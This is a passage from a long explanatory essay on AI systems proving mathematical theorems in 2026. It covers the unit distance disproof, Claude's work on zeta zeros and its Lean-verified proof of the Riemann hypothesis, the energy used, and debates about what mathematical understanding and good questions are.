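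He does allow for surprise. When he thought about the conjecture, it never occurred to him to try to disprove it. If experts gave it only a 5 per cent chance of being false, the hint to look for a counterexample would be worth about 4.3 bits instead of one.

For comparison, Larry Guth and Nets Katz had solved a closely related Erdős problem about how many different distances a set of points must have. Their proof used several surprising ideas with no obvious connection to the problem. Gowers guesses that an expert would have needed much longer hints to find it, though he says he is speculating wildly. The contrast helps explain why Gowers, who first thought the model had proved the unit distance conjecture, was relieved to learn that it had disproved it.

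Even so, he doubted that progress was about to level off. He could see that happening only if AI, for some fundamental reason, explores possible hints much less efficiently than people do. He saw no obvious sign of this in the model's reasoning, though he acknowledged that each written step might hide a lot of extra thought. He also pointed out that people find proofs with long hints very difficult. So even if machines did stall there, people would struggle to compete with them at solving problems.

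### More attempts or better ones

Hint length also gives a rough way to separate good judgement from the number of attempts. If a proof needs $k$ bits of hints and a machine finds it after $N$ attempts, trying hints blindly accounts for about $\log_2 N$ of those bits, and good choices about what to try must supply the rest.

In 2023 a Google DeepMind system made progress on the cap set problem, which asks how many points one can choose from a certain kind of grid with no three in a line. It needed "a couple of million suggestions", according to a report quoted by Willison (2023). Two million attempts correspond to about 21 bits. A program scored the suggestions, so the search had some guidance, but much of the progress clearly came from the number of attempts.

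The unit distance proof apparently took far less. In *On LLM Math Capabilities* (2026), the AI researcher Dmitry Rybin estimates that it took at most one or two million tokens, which he thinks would cost under 100 dollars. He started from OpenAI's 120-page summary of the model's reasoning and assumed that the full version was 20 times as long. The factor of 20 is a guess, so the true figure could easily be several times higher or lower.

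At 150 words a minute, a person could speak that many tokens in two to four working weeks. If Rybin is roughly right, any mathematician could have done as much thinking as the model did, and some surely spent longer on the problem. In that case, speed and the ability to run many copies can't be the main reason the model succeeded where people had failed.

Suppose the hints came to 20 bits, and the model needed 1,000 tokens to reject each wrong idea. With 1.5 million tokens it could try only 1,500 ideas, which accounts for about 10.5 bits. The other 9.5 would have to come from choosing better ideas to try. These numbers are invented, and a proper measurement would need an agreed list of hints and a count of the ideas the model tried.

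Luck probably doesn't explain the missing bits. OpenAI reran its models on the problem with varying amounts of computing, and according to Understanding AI's reading of the resulting chart, the internal model succeeded about half the time when given the most computing. But the model's tendencies may have suited this problem unusually well. The best match among 100 problems would look about 6.6 bits better than a typical one, and OpenAI hasn't said how many problems were in its collection. Choosing the most impressive success could therefore explain much of the apparent judgement.

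Understanding AI also reports that Xiao Ma, a researcher at the University of Michigan, got the publicly available GPT-5.5 to disprove the conjecture by giving it a small hint. So the difference between a model that could disprove it alone and one that couldn't may have been only a few bits of information.

### Whether machines have a nose

By August, after OpenAI had announced its ten solved problems, Gowers had a clearer idea of where people might still be ahead. He thinks good mathematicians have a "nose" for when they are making progress, which lets them drop most approaches early. A machine that knows more and works faster can succeed without one, as long as the search doesn't branch too much. If a problem requires a deep enough search, even a computer would need to discard most options.

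His evidence comes partly from using GPT-5.6 Pro. It often suggested approaches that sounded promising until he thought about them carefully. It also tended to report that it had reduced his question to a narrower one, which impressed him less after five such reports without obvious progress.

He gives two reasons why training might not teach a model to judge which ideas are worth pursuing. Published proofs leave out the dead ends, so they contain few examples of people deciding that an idea isn't working. Training also puts little pressure on a system to be selective if it can try nearly everything. Developers could counter this by penalising a model during training for exploring too many dead ends.

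Gowers also argued that if models were better than everyone at every part of mathematics, their speed would have produced a flood of results. Two months later OpenAI released more than 700 manuscripts, which looks much like the flood he described. But a company can also get more results by buying more computing, so the number of manuscripts doesn't show whether the model has a good sense of which ideas to pursue. The cost per result would be more informative if it included failed attempts. Willison (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that it spent less than 2,000 dollars on each of the ten August results, but that figure leaves out the failures.

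An AI proof would convince Gowers if it surprised him as much as a 2016 breakthrough on the cap set problem, which used a method unlike anything he had considered. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* predicts that people would still argue about whether the AI's method was already in its training data.

### The run on zeta zeros

A result from August 2026 has a much better record of the resources the machine used. The *Riemann zeta function* describes how the prime numbers are distributed, and its zeros are the points where it equals zero. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the zeros that matter for the primes lie on one vertical line. This conjecture, called the Riemann hypothesis, was still unproved in August 2026.

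Mathematicians had instead proved that at least a certain fraction of the zeros lie on the line. Norman Levinson proved this for a third of them in 1974, and Brian Conrey for two-fifths in 1989. By 2026 people had raised the figure to 41.6 per cent, a gain of less than two percentage points in 37 years. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that an unreleased version of Claude had raised it to 67.2 per cent.

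Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician, had asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis itself. It tried 650 ideas and none worked. He told it to try again, and over a day and a half it coordinated about 60 copies of itself. Two developed the key ideas, and 13 others contributed to them. Another 30 tried to develop new ideas and failed, 13 checked the arguments, and two helped write the paper. The two sessions produced 31 million tokens in total. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians examined the result, and Claude and another employee produced a proof in Lean.

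A person would need about 2,600 hours to speak 31 million tokens, which is roughly 16 months of full-time work. Running many copies at once explains why the work took only days, but mathematicians had together spent far more than a year on this question. So the total amount of thinking can't explain why they were still at 41.6 per cent.

Breadth of knowledge explains more of the result. In 1973 Hugh Montgomery introduced techniques for studying the zeros of the Riemann zeta function that assumed the Riemann hypothesis. Several mathematicians recently found ways to use them without that assumption, and Claude combined their work with a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri. Anthropic revised its account of the proof three days later to credit another mathematician, Aryan, for some of the earlier work.

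Persistence mattered too, and some of it came from Sumner, whose messages were mostly variations on "keep going". Anthropic thinks they helped Claude overcome its initial scepticism about making any progress. The 650 failed ideas amount to about 9.3 bits of search, and trying ten times as many would have added only 3.3 more. The second session instead went much deeper, which could reflect better judgement about what to pursue or just more work on each idea. We can't tell which from the published totals.

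### Energy

A human brain uses about 20 watts, or 40 kilowatt-hours (kWh) over a working year of 2,000 hours. An electric kettle uses about the same amount of energy in 20 hours of boiling.

Anthropic doesn't say how much energy its run took, but we can estimate it roughly. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a typical ChatGPT query used about 0.3 watt-hours to produce 500 tokens, or 0.0006 watt-hours a token. At that rate, 31 million tokens would take about 19 kWh, roughly half the energy a brain uses in a working year.

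This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten either way, so the range is about 2 to 190 kWh. Epoch's estimate was for an older model, and the unreleased Claude may be much larger or run on more efficient chips. A research agent also keeps rereading long documents and its own notes, which uses energy but adds no output tokens. So the machine may have used less energy than the mathematician or several times more.

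The comparison also depends on what we include. The brain uses about 175 kWh over a whole year, including the hours outside work. Over thirty years of growing up and studying, it uses about 5,300 kWh, not counting the rest of the body.

Training makes the biggest difference to the machine's energy use. Meta reported in 2024 that training the largest version of its Llama 3.1 model took 30.8 million hours on chips that draw up to 700 watts. That is about 22 million kWh, or 540,000 working years of a brain, and the newest models have probably needed more. Attributing all of it to one theorem would be unfair, because the same model does much other work. If a model that took that much energy to train produced ten trillion tokens, the share for 31 million of them would be about 68 kWh, more than three times the estimated energy for generating them.

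The zeta-zeros run falls somewhere near the range of a human career on all of these counts except the one that attributes the whole of training to a single result. The Navier–Stokes run produced about 4,200 times as many tokens. At the same energy per token, it would have used about 78,000 kWh, as much as a brain uses in nearly 2,000 working years. In hint length, though, a factor of 4,200 is equivalent to only about 12 bits.

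### What this implies for conversion efficiency

Chollet claims that people are near the limit in how much skill they gain from a given amount of experience, and none of these results refutes that. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on more than 15 trillion tokens, while someone who read two books a week for 70 years would read about one billion. If the newest models were trained on at least as much text as Llama, they have had at least 15,000 times as much as that reader, and could outperform people even if they learn less efficiently.

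This suggests that people learn more efficiently than today's language models, perhaps partly because of their priors, but it doesn't show that people are close to ideal learners.

The unit distance proof is stronger evidence about mathematicians as a group. Erdős's grid dates from 1946 and the towers from 1964, so the main ingredients had been in print for 62 years before they were combined. Anyone who made the best possible use of the published literature would have found the proof long ago. Mathematicians collectively fell well short of that, even if each reasoned about as well as one person could with what he or she knew.

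People could close some of this gap by talking more to colleagues in distant fields. To test the claim about individuals, someone would have to train a model on about as much text as one mathematician reads and then give it new problems. If a model reached research level on a billion tokens, it would be hard to argue that people are near the limit.

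## The proof of the Riemann hypothesis and how it was checked

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who had announced the Jacobian counterexample in July, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as computer code. He said he had found it with Claude, which in August had proved only that 67.2 per cent of the zeros lie on Riemann's line. The new proof shows that all of them do. It also covers the *generalised Riemann hypothesis*, the same statement for a large family of related functions.

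Many of the Erdős problems that AI solved had been obscure, but the Riemann hypothesis was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics, so mathematicians had not forgotten it.

### What Riemann conjectured

The zeta function begins as an infinite sum:

$$\zeta(s)=1+\frac{1}{2^s}+\frac{1}{3^s}+\frac{1}{4^s}+\cdots$$

In the 18th century Leonhard Euler showed that this sum equals a product with one factor for each prime, so facts about the function are also facts about primes. Riemann extended the function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and mathematicians understand these zeros completely. It is also zero at infinitely many other points, all with real parts between 0 and 1. In 1859 Riemann conjectured that all of these other zeros have real part ½.

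The zeros determine the error in the best simple estimate of how many primes there are below a number $x$. For a trillion, the estimate is about 37,607,950,000, only about 38,000 too many. Each zero adds a wave to the error, and the wave from a zero with real part $\sigma$ grows roughly as $x^\sigma$. If all the real parts are ½, the error is never much larger than $\sqrt{x}$, and at a trillion it must be under about 1.1 million. A single zero with real part ¾ would eventually produce much larger errors.

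### Why it lasted 167 years

By 2021 Dave Platt and Timothy Trudgian had confirmed that the first 12 trillion zeros lie on the line, but no such calculation could rule out an exception further along. Number theorists had good reason to be cautious about such evidence. The Mertens conjecture, which would have implied the Riemann hypothesis, holds for every number anyone has tested, yet Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele proved in 1985 that it is false.

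Theoretical work had not come close to a proof either. Before October 2026 nobody had published a proof that the real parts stay below any fixed number less than 1, even 0.999. Many experts spent little time working directly on the problem because they saw no clear way to solve it, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

*The Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a survey from February, describes a way to approximate the zeros using only a few primes. With the primes below 13, the method gives the first 50 zeros, the best to about 55 decimal places and the worst to about three. The approximations provably lie on the line. To turn this into a proof, someone would have to show that they approach the true zeros as the number of primes grows, and the survey offers that only as a possible strategy.

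### Six weeks with Claude

Alpöge described the work in a four-page note on his website. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), citing the note, reports that he started in earnest on 6 October by adapting existing methods and was looking at the distribution of primes by 20 October. On 15 November a combination of several methods gave him the breakthrough, and he reached the generalised hypothesis the next day.

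He was unusually well placed to do this, as a number theorist who had studied under the Fields medalist Manjul Bhargava and had already spent months doing mathematics with Claude. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) lists several of the results. One is a set of Hadamard matrices, which are square tables of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. The set includes a table with 668 rows, the smallest size that was still missing.

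Alpöge says he steered the research towards a promising approach. He began from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler number system. One step of that proof has no counterpart for ordinary whole numbers, and Alpöge says he replaced it with a long chain of transformations.

He credits Claude with working out how long the chain had to be and with most of the crucial steps near the end, when it "far outpaced me". In a footnote that Hindustan Times quotes, he admits he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. He based his description of them on a machine-written summary and warns that it "might make zero sense".

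This account comes from one participant, who works for the company that makes Claude. The announcement didn't specify which version of Claude he used. Estimating the length of the hint Alpöge supplied, in Gowers's sense, would require a record of six weeks of prompts and failed attempts, which can't fit in a four-page note.

### The idea of the proof

To count the points on a curve in a system with finitely many numbers, Stepanov constructed a polynomial that is zero many times over at every point. For example, $(x-3)^{10}$ is zero ten times over at 3. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repetitions, so if it is zero ten times over at each point, there can be at most 100 points.

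Differentiating a polynomial can confirm that one of its zeros is repeated. Whole numbers have no derivatives, but they have a similar conflict between divisibility and size. A whole number divisible by both $2^{10}$ and $3^{10}$ is either zero or at least $6^{10}$, about 60 million. So proving that a number is divisible by both powers, not zero and smaller than $6^{10}$ gives a contradiction.

Alpöge's chain consists of *theta lifts*, each of which turns a highly symmetric function into one with a different kind of symmetry. According to the expositions so far, a chain of $m$ lifts produces objects whose divisibility depends on $R$, the amount by which a certain sum over the primes up to $x$ differs from its expected value. The proof bounds the size of these objects from above and below. The same enormous main term appears in both bounds and cancels, which shows that $mR$ is at most the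 accumulated error.

The error grows roughly as $m^2$, so a longer chain isn't always better. In a simplified version where the total error is $m^2+x$, dividing by $m$ gives

$$R\le m+\frac{x}{m}$$

For $x$ equal to one million, different lengths give these limits:

| Lifts in the chain | Limit on the deviation |
|---|---|
| 10 | 100,010 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 100,000 | 100,010 |

The best length is $\sqrt{x}$, or 1,000 here. It makes the limit a small multiple of $\sqrt{x}$, the size of error that the Riemann hypothesis requires. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that Claude suggested this length. Anyone who already had the inequality could find the length with school calculus. The hard part is building the lifts and proving that the error grows no faster, which is where the proof needs so much other mathematics. After a preliminary look, Terence Tao wrote that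 the proof appears to use the full strength of several major modern theories.

### Checking 17 million lines

The code runs to 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Someone who read one line a second for 2,000 hours a year would need almost two and a half years to read it all. The checkers therefore used programs to check nearly everything except the statement of the theorem. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology logged his checks publicly, and the Lean and Mathlib communities ran their own.

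They first had to check what the code proves, because a flawless proof of the wrong statement would pass every other test. Mathlib already contained a definition of the Riemann hypothesis, a few lines long, which experts had reviewed. The hypothesis is that if zeta is zero at $s$, and $s$ is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of $s$ is ½. Sutherland used a comparison tool to confirm that the code proves this statement and four others, including versions of the generalised hypothesis.

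This step was much easier than it had been for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof in September, where, as Liu notes, people disputed whether the formal statement captured the real problem. The Riemann hypothesis is short to state, and people had written the Lean version before any proof existed, so it could not have been tailored to one.

The next step was compilation, in which Lean checks every file and reports an error wherever a step doesn't follow. All the files compiled. This took 21 hours on a powerful rented machine, according to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*.

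But Lean code can compile without proving its theorem. Lean allows an author to write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and a single "sorry" in a minor lemma allows everything built on that lemma to compile. An author can also add an axiom. As noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains, Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, which exposes such additions. For this proof, the list contained only the three standard axioms that Mathlib uses.

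Lean itself could still have had a bug. A small part of the program, the *kernel*, checks whether each step is valid, and programmers have written other versions of it in different languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another. One independent checker, nanoda, accepted the proof in about 28 minutes and another, con-leche, in just over three. A third, lean4lean, stopped on five files because they exceeded its limit on computing steps, and accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit.

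Lean files can also run programs, so a malicious author could in theory tamper with the check. The communities therefore tested an exported copy that contained only the proof.

On 21 November the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed a joint statement certifying both the theorem's statement and its proof. The passages quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) express "full confidence" that the proof is correct. Menow's *Claude face à Riemann* notes that Sutherland's log still listed some complete rechecks as running the next day. The separate checks that had finished agreed, and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated them and found no errors.

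I think that makes the theorem about as certain as any recent result in mathematics, and more certain than most long proofs that only a few referees have read. The remaining doubt is about Lean's axioms. Con-leche has a formal proof that it can't accept an incorrect argument, but by Gödel's second theorem any such guarantee has to rest on further assumptions. A contradiction in Lean's axioms would also undermine a great deal of other mathematics.

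None of the checkers can show who had which idea or why the argument works. Hadari and Koberda (2026) observe in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* that once the two organisations had certified the proof, mathematicians could explain publicly why they accepted the theorem, but not yet why it was true.

### The precedent of Fermat's Last Theorem

Claude had already produced a formal proof almost this long. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n+b^n=c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, using a lot of earlier number theory. In 2024 the mathematician Kevin Buzzard began translating the proof into Lean on a multi-year grant, and planned to start by assuming any result known by about the 1980s.

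In September 2026 Claude finished the whole project in eleven days. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) puts the result at about fourteen million lines, or nearly 1.3 million lines a day.

People already understood Wiles's proof, so the Fermat project tested Claude's ability to translate mathematics and fill in its background, not to discover it. The project also helps explain why the Riemann code is so long. Mathlib lacks much of advanced number theory, so Claude had to build what was missing. Volunteers who mapped the Riemann proof found that the final argument takes up only 6.6 per cent of it, or a little over a million lines.

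Computational Complexity discusses the *de Bruijn factor*, which is the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the human version. Nobody can calculate it for the Riemann proof, because there is no finished human version. On 23 November Alpöge apologised and said he had been joking when he claimed that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. Many early reports had repeated the claim.

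### From 17 million lines to 113,000

Alpöge expected others to simplify the argument massively, and probably right away. Volunteers began by deleting everything that the final theorem didn't use. That removed only about 8 per cent of the code, and they never got the trimmed version to compile.

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released two complete rewrites. Claude wrote all the code and explanations, and the researchers gave direction and advice.

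| Version | Files | Lines of code | Lines with comments and blanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 175,187 | about 15 million | 17.4 million |
| Readable | 801 | 300,000 | 477,000 |
| Compact | 792 | 76,000 | 113,000 |

The compact version is about 154 times shorter than the original, counting every line. It compiles in an hour or two on an ordinary computer that already has Mathlib. Rubinstein finished checking it on 26 November, and Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that his software found no errors.

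Sernau has given only a rough description of his method, reported by ITHome. He expanded the definitions until he had one long, flat proof, looked for simplifications in it, and then packed the steps back into definitions. This exposed repetition that had been spread across separate files. Some parts needed new mathematics, including an argument that let him remove everything connected with Vandiver's conjecture, another old problem about primes.

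The volunteers had been looking for code that did nothing, but nearly every part of the original contributed to the proof. It was long because Claude had taken very long routes to results that it could have reached quickly or avoided altogether. The first proof was at least 150 times longer than it needed to be. The true ratio may be higher, since one developer claimed to have covered about 70 per cent of the argument in 35,000 lines with GPT-6.2 Sol on a $100 subscription, and at that rate a complete version would take about 50,000 lines.

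The shortest proof isn't necessarily the best one, and Sernau's readable version has four times as much code as his compact one. *How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?* (2026) examines whether anyone can measure the distance between a machine's proof and a human-style one. A proof checker can't measure this because it only certifies that each proof is correct.

The proof's length is not good evidence that Claude reasons badly. Claude can write lines of code with very little effort, and once it had a proof that worked, it had no obvious reason to look for a shorter one. People's first proofs can be clumsy too. In 1799 Paolo Ruffini took about 500 pages to argue that no general formula solves equations of the fifth degree, and his argument had a gap. Niels Henrik Abel proved it in six pages in 1824.

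People have also shortened machine proofs. OpenAI's October manuscripts included a 49-page proof of the *quasi-Riemann hypothesis*, the weaker statement that the real parts of the zeros stay below some fixed number less than 1. Within weeks, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he could summarise its argument in half a page, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*. *Proof of Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using ℚ(i)* (Ji, 2026) gives a shorter proof that no zero has a real part above 599/600. Ignoring smaller factors, this limits the error in the estimated number of primes below $10^{6000}$ to around $10^{5990}$, while the full hypothesis limits it to around $10^{3000}$.

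### Certain but not yet understood

By the end of November mathematicians had several expositions of the Riemann proof, but specialists had not fully checked any of them. Rubinstein wrote a 15-step outline and a longer guide with help from Claude and two other AI systems. A 265-page draft of the guide, dated 22 November, still lacked readable proofs of several intermediate results. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* also describes a 1,687-page account by a volunteer project and a 1,155-page one by the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki. Both accounts relied heavily on AI.

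The method may already have been applied more widely than it is understood. On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced an extension to the zeta functions of some larger number fields. A check the next day confirmed that the code compiles but found that it assumes three outside theorems. Nobody has yet confirmed that the code states those theorems correctly, so this result is much less secure than Alpöge's.

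Mathematicians reacted to the proof in sharply different ways. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* collects many of their comments. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "completely outrageous" to release a proof without fully understanding it, and Andrew Granville of the Université de Montréal called the release "garbled". Radziwiłł complained that the proof doesn't answer the question "why?" at all. James Maynard of Oxford thought the proof could rank among the greatest results in mathematics once people understand it properly.

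The geometer Shing-Tung Yau was more comfortable with finding a result first and working out the reasons later. In an interview reported by the Hong Kong news site HK01, he said that physicists, chemists and biologists often work this way, and that mathematicians may now do the same. He still thinks machines are much better at solving problems than at asking important questions.

Some of the criticism is about whether understanding is the aim of mathematics, which is a separate question from how well machines can prove theorems. But understanding also has a practical use, because mathematicians need to understand the proof to apply its ideas in other branches of mathematics. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile compared a correct and understood proof to a Rosetta Stone, because it would complete a partial dictionary between those branches.

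The hypothesis is another of the Clay Mathematics Institute's Millennium problems. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, called the announcement one of "historic significance", but on the day of the release the institute still listed the problem as unsolved. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years after that, and general acceptance by mathematicians. Code on a personal website is unlikely to count as publication, so the wait may not have started.

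### What people had missed

The Riemann hypothesis was open for 167 years, but mathematicians had the tools for this proof for a few decades at most, unless a simpler version can do without the recent ones. Filippo Nuccio, a number theorist who studied an early AI-led breakdown of the code, wrote that the proof contains basically all the number theory of the last 50 years. One part uses *Euler systems*, a technique that dates from around 1990.

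They also had sensible reasons to work on other things. A mathematician who spends ten years on the Riemann hypothesis and fails may have little to show for it, whereas Alpöge risked six weeks. Part of the machine's contribution was therefore to reduce the time lost if an attempt failed. Experts may also have overestimated how unlikely success was. According to *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, an opinion column in The New Indian Express, Tao suggested in October that a solution shouldn't be expected before 2050. If that is accurate, even a leading mathematician who uses AI extensively was wrong by about 24 years.

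Breadth of knowledge was probably a harder limit than time. Alpöge is a professional number theorist, and he still hadn't mastered some of the number theory in his own proof. A team of specialists could have covered all the fields, but somebody would first have had to realise which fields to combine and persuade the specialists to join. Claude had enough of that knowledge to try combinations without asking anyone.

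It is harder to judge how much the proof depended on Alpöge. In August, Claude tried to prove the hypothesis with little guidance beyond Jarred Sumner's encouragement, and failed. Three months later, it succeeded with Alpöge, a specialist, choosing the direction. This suggests that a good choice of direction helped a lot, but Alpöge also worked for much longer and may have had a better model. Anthropic could better separate the effects of the direction and the model by giving the August version Alpöge's starting idea and the November version only encouragement.

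## Judging the work that is not proving theorems

No program can check whether somebody has understood the Riemann proof or chosen a good question to ask next. The First Proof test uses unpublished research results to test AI systems. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) says that finding interesting conjectures and the right definitions is at least as important as proving the conjectures, but acknowledges that it has no concrete proposal for measuring how well an AI system does this.

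The philosopher Philip Kitcher divided mathematical practice into five parts: the language mathematicians use, the statements they accept, their ways of reasoning, the questions they consider important, and their standards and aims. Hadari and Koberda explain that for Kitcher, mathematics progresses through changes to the whole arrangement, and adding accepted statements is only part of that. FrontierMath and the Erdős problems measure additions to the accepted statements. Someone would have to decide what mathematics is for before scoring the other four parts.

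### Human understanding as the aim

*On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), by the geometer William Thurston, gives the best-known answer. Thurston asked how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics. He thought it was a mistake to ask how they prove theorems, because that question assumes that progress consists of theorems. Many mathematicians disliked the 1976 computer-assisted proof that four colours are enough for any map. Thurston thought they already believed the theorem but also wanted to understand it.

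Thurston was also defending his own work. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had warned against speculative mathematics in 1993, and that one of their examples was a major theorem of Thurston's whose full proof he never published. Jaffe and Quinn replied to him in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* (1994) that understanding comes on many levels, and that a mathematician of his extraordinary power should be careful about generalising from what satisfied him. Anyone who makes human understanding the standard has to say whose understanding counts, because an explanation that was perfect for Thurston might be useless to a student.

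Thurston later went further and said that mathematics exists only in a living community that spreads understanding, a remark quoted in *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019). On that view, a theorem that nobody has understood is not yet mathematics. Many mathematicians now talk this way. An essay in Boston Review reports that nine in ten of one department's grant proposals to the US National Science Foundation used the word "understand" in the abstract. In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Collas (2026) claims that what machines now produce was always the residue of mathematical work, never its product. But in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026) doubts that mathematicians agree on whether they are trying to foster understanding or to discover new mathematics. A theorem that nobody understands can also still be used to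 prove another.

If Thurston is right, the best mathematics is whatever gives people the most understanding for the time they spend on it, so a machine would get no credit for a beautiful theory that no human could follow.

People could set the standard for such mathematics without being the best at producing it. Most diners can judge a restaurant's food but couldn't cook it. A good supervisor often chooses a better thesis problem than the student would have, although the student is the one who has to learn from it. Similarly, a machine that had studied what mathematicians find illuminating might choose questions that people judge to be better than any a human would choose.

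Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, look for a middle position in case machines come to match experts at everything. They reject three views: that mathematics is only symbol manipulation, so it makes no difference who does it; that human thought has a permanent special status whatever machines achieve; and that human thinking should be given up as pointless. They note that people still play chess, train with engines and invent new kinds of competition, although engines have been unbeatable for a long time. They compare the change to the one Copernicus began, since people still have good reasons to care more about the Earth than about other planets, even though it is not the centre of the universe.

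That lets someone accept Thurston's aim without claiming that people are best at pursuing it. It doesn't settle who should choose the questions when people and machines disagree. Chess doesn't help much here, because its rules define winning.

### What the best possible work would be

An optimum is easiest to define for explanations. The best explanation for a given group of readers and a given number of hours is the one that leaves them able to solve the most new problems. Researchers could give 100 graduate students a human's explanation of a proof and another 100 a machine's, then test both groups on new problems that need the same ideas. The "odorless" machine proofs that Klowden and Tao worry about would do badly in this experiment, because they give readers little sense of where the difficulty lies or how the argument might generalise, even though they pass every formal check.

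For definitions, Barkeshli and colleagues discuss a measure that researchers already use for computer programs. It is how much a definition shortens everything written so far:

$$\text{value}=\text{old length}-\text{length of definition}-\text{new length}$$

Suppose a body of mathematics takes 1,000 symbols to write, and rewriting it with a new definition reduces that to 450. If the definition itself takes 20 symbols, its value is the net saving of 530. For a fixed body of mathematics, some definition has the highest value, even if nobody can find it.

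But the best definitions mostly shorten mathematics that nobody has written yet. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, contrasts Abel's proof that equations of the fifth degree have no general formula with the later theory of Évariste Galois, which explained why through the symmetries of an equation's solutions. Abel would get all the credit on a test that counted solved problems, but mathematicians have largely forgotten his original proof and use Galois's framework everywhere.

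Theories have the same problem on a larger scale. One could score a theory by how much it shortens the hints needed for other proofs. If it cut the hints an expert needs from 20 bits to 12 on each of 100 problems, a blind search for each set of hints would take 1/256 as many guesses. Nobody has measured a theory this way, and the reduction might take decades to appear. Robert Langlands set out the ideas behind his programme in a 17-page handwritten letter. Hadari and Koberda note that it has since led to thousands of pages of mathematics and several Fields Medals. A count made on the day the letter arrived would not have predicted this.

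Questions are harder still to judge, because a performer with unlimited resources wouldn't need them. Barkeshli and colleagues imagine an oracle that can settle any provable statement, and ask why it would make conjectures. Choosing a question well matters only when time is limited, so the sensible standard is the resource-rational one, by which the best question has the highest expected gain for the effort. If a year's work has a 1 per cent chance of finding an answer worth 100, the expected gain is 1. If the same work has a 50 per cent chance of finding an answer worth only 5, the expected gain is 2.5. The calculation is easy, but someone has to decide what each answer is worth.

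Mathematicians may agree about those values more than one would expect. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) compares various measures of interest with the theorems that mathematicians single out in papers and formal libraries. It finds that mathematicians largely share a sense of what is interesting. Individual authors differ in how they weigh what makes a theorem interesting but, surprisingly, branches of mathematics don't. The choices are also partly predictable in advance, and a language model acting as judge complements the other measures. These results make it more reasonable to score taste, though authors may sometimes single out a theorem just because it's famous.

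### Human mathematics as a small part of what is provable

Another possibility is that some mathematics is important whatever people think of it. Barkeshli and colleagues picture everything provable from a set of axioms as a vast network. Each statement is a point, and each step of reasoning links the statements it uses to the one it proves. Because a step can use several statements, they call the network a *hypergraph*, meaning that one link can join more than two points.

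Almost all provable statements are worthless. If we start with 10 proven statements and join every pair with "and", we get roughly 100 new ones. Repeating this gives 10,000, and after seven rounds there are about 10^128. All of them are true, but nobody would want to read them. Human mathematics is a tiny part of what can be proved, and Barkeshli and colleagues cite evidence that it grows enormously more slowly than the whole.

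Barkeshli and colleagues suggest several features that might distinguish the ribbon. One is *efficiency*, the length of a statement's shortest proof divided by the length of the statement, though this can't be all that mathematicians mean by importance. Fermat's Last Theorem scores high because it takes one line to state and an enormous amount of mathematics to prove. But the self-referring statement whose shortest proof in Peano arithmetic has at least a googolplex symbols would score far higher than any theorem people care about. A statement might also matter because many other proofs use it, or because it connects two separate fields. They leave open whether such features belong to the whole network or only to the part people have explored.

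They also offer three possible definitions of an ideal human mathematics:

1. Everything people would eventually reach if they kept doing mathematics forever.
2. Everything people would accept as belonging to it, if an oracle with access to the whole network asked them about each statement.
3. Whatever grows out of the questions people would ask such an oracle.

All three use people as the standard. The first may depend on historical accidents. The second requires people to judge statements that may be too long for them to read. The third depends on what people already know, since nobody in 1700 would have asked about Galois's symmetries. Barkeshli and colleagues add that the ideal can't have a sharp boundary, because if some whole numbers were uninteresting, the smallest of them would be interesting for that reason.

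They also ask whether the ideal is unique. Suppose two groups of mathematicians each had an oracle but couldn't communicate. If both ended up with much the same mathematics, there would be a single target, and we could ask whether people or machines were closer to it. If their mathematics kept diverging, there would be no single best choice of questions, and a machine's choices wouldn't necessarily be worse than ours for being different.

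Hadari and Koberda propose something close to a real version of this experiment: building many artificial communities of mathematicians with different abilities, concepts and aims, and seeing which ideas keep appearing. If nearly all the communities invented the concept of a group, that would be good evidence that it is more than a human habit. Varying the communities' working memory would also test Aenugu's claim that a small working memory encourages abstraction. But communities trained on human papers would agree partly because they had read the same papers, so the most informative ones would have to start from little more than axioms, as AlphaZero started from the rules of chess.

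### What machines have proposed so far

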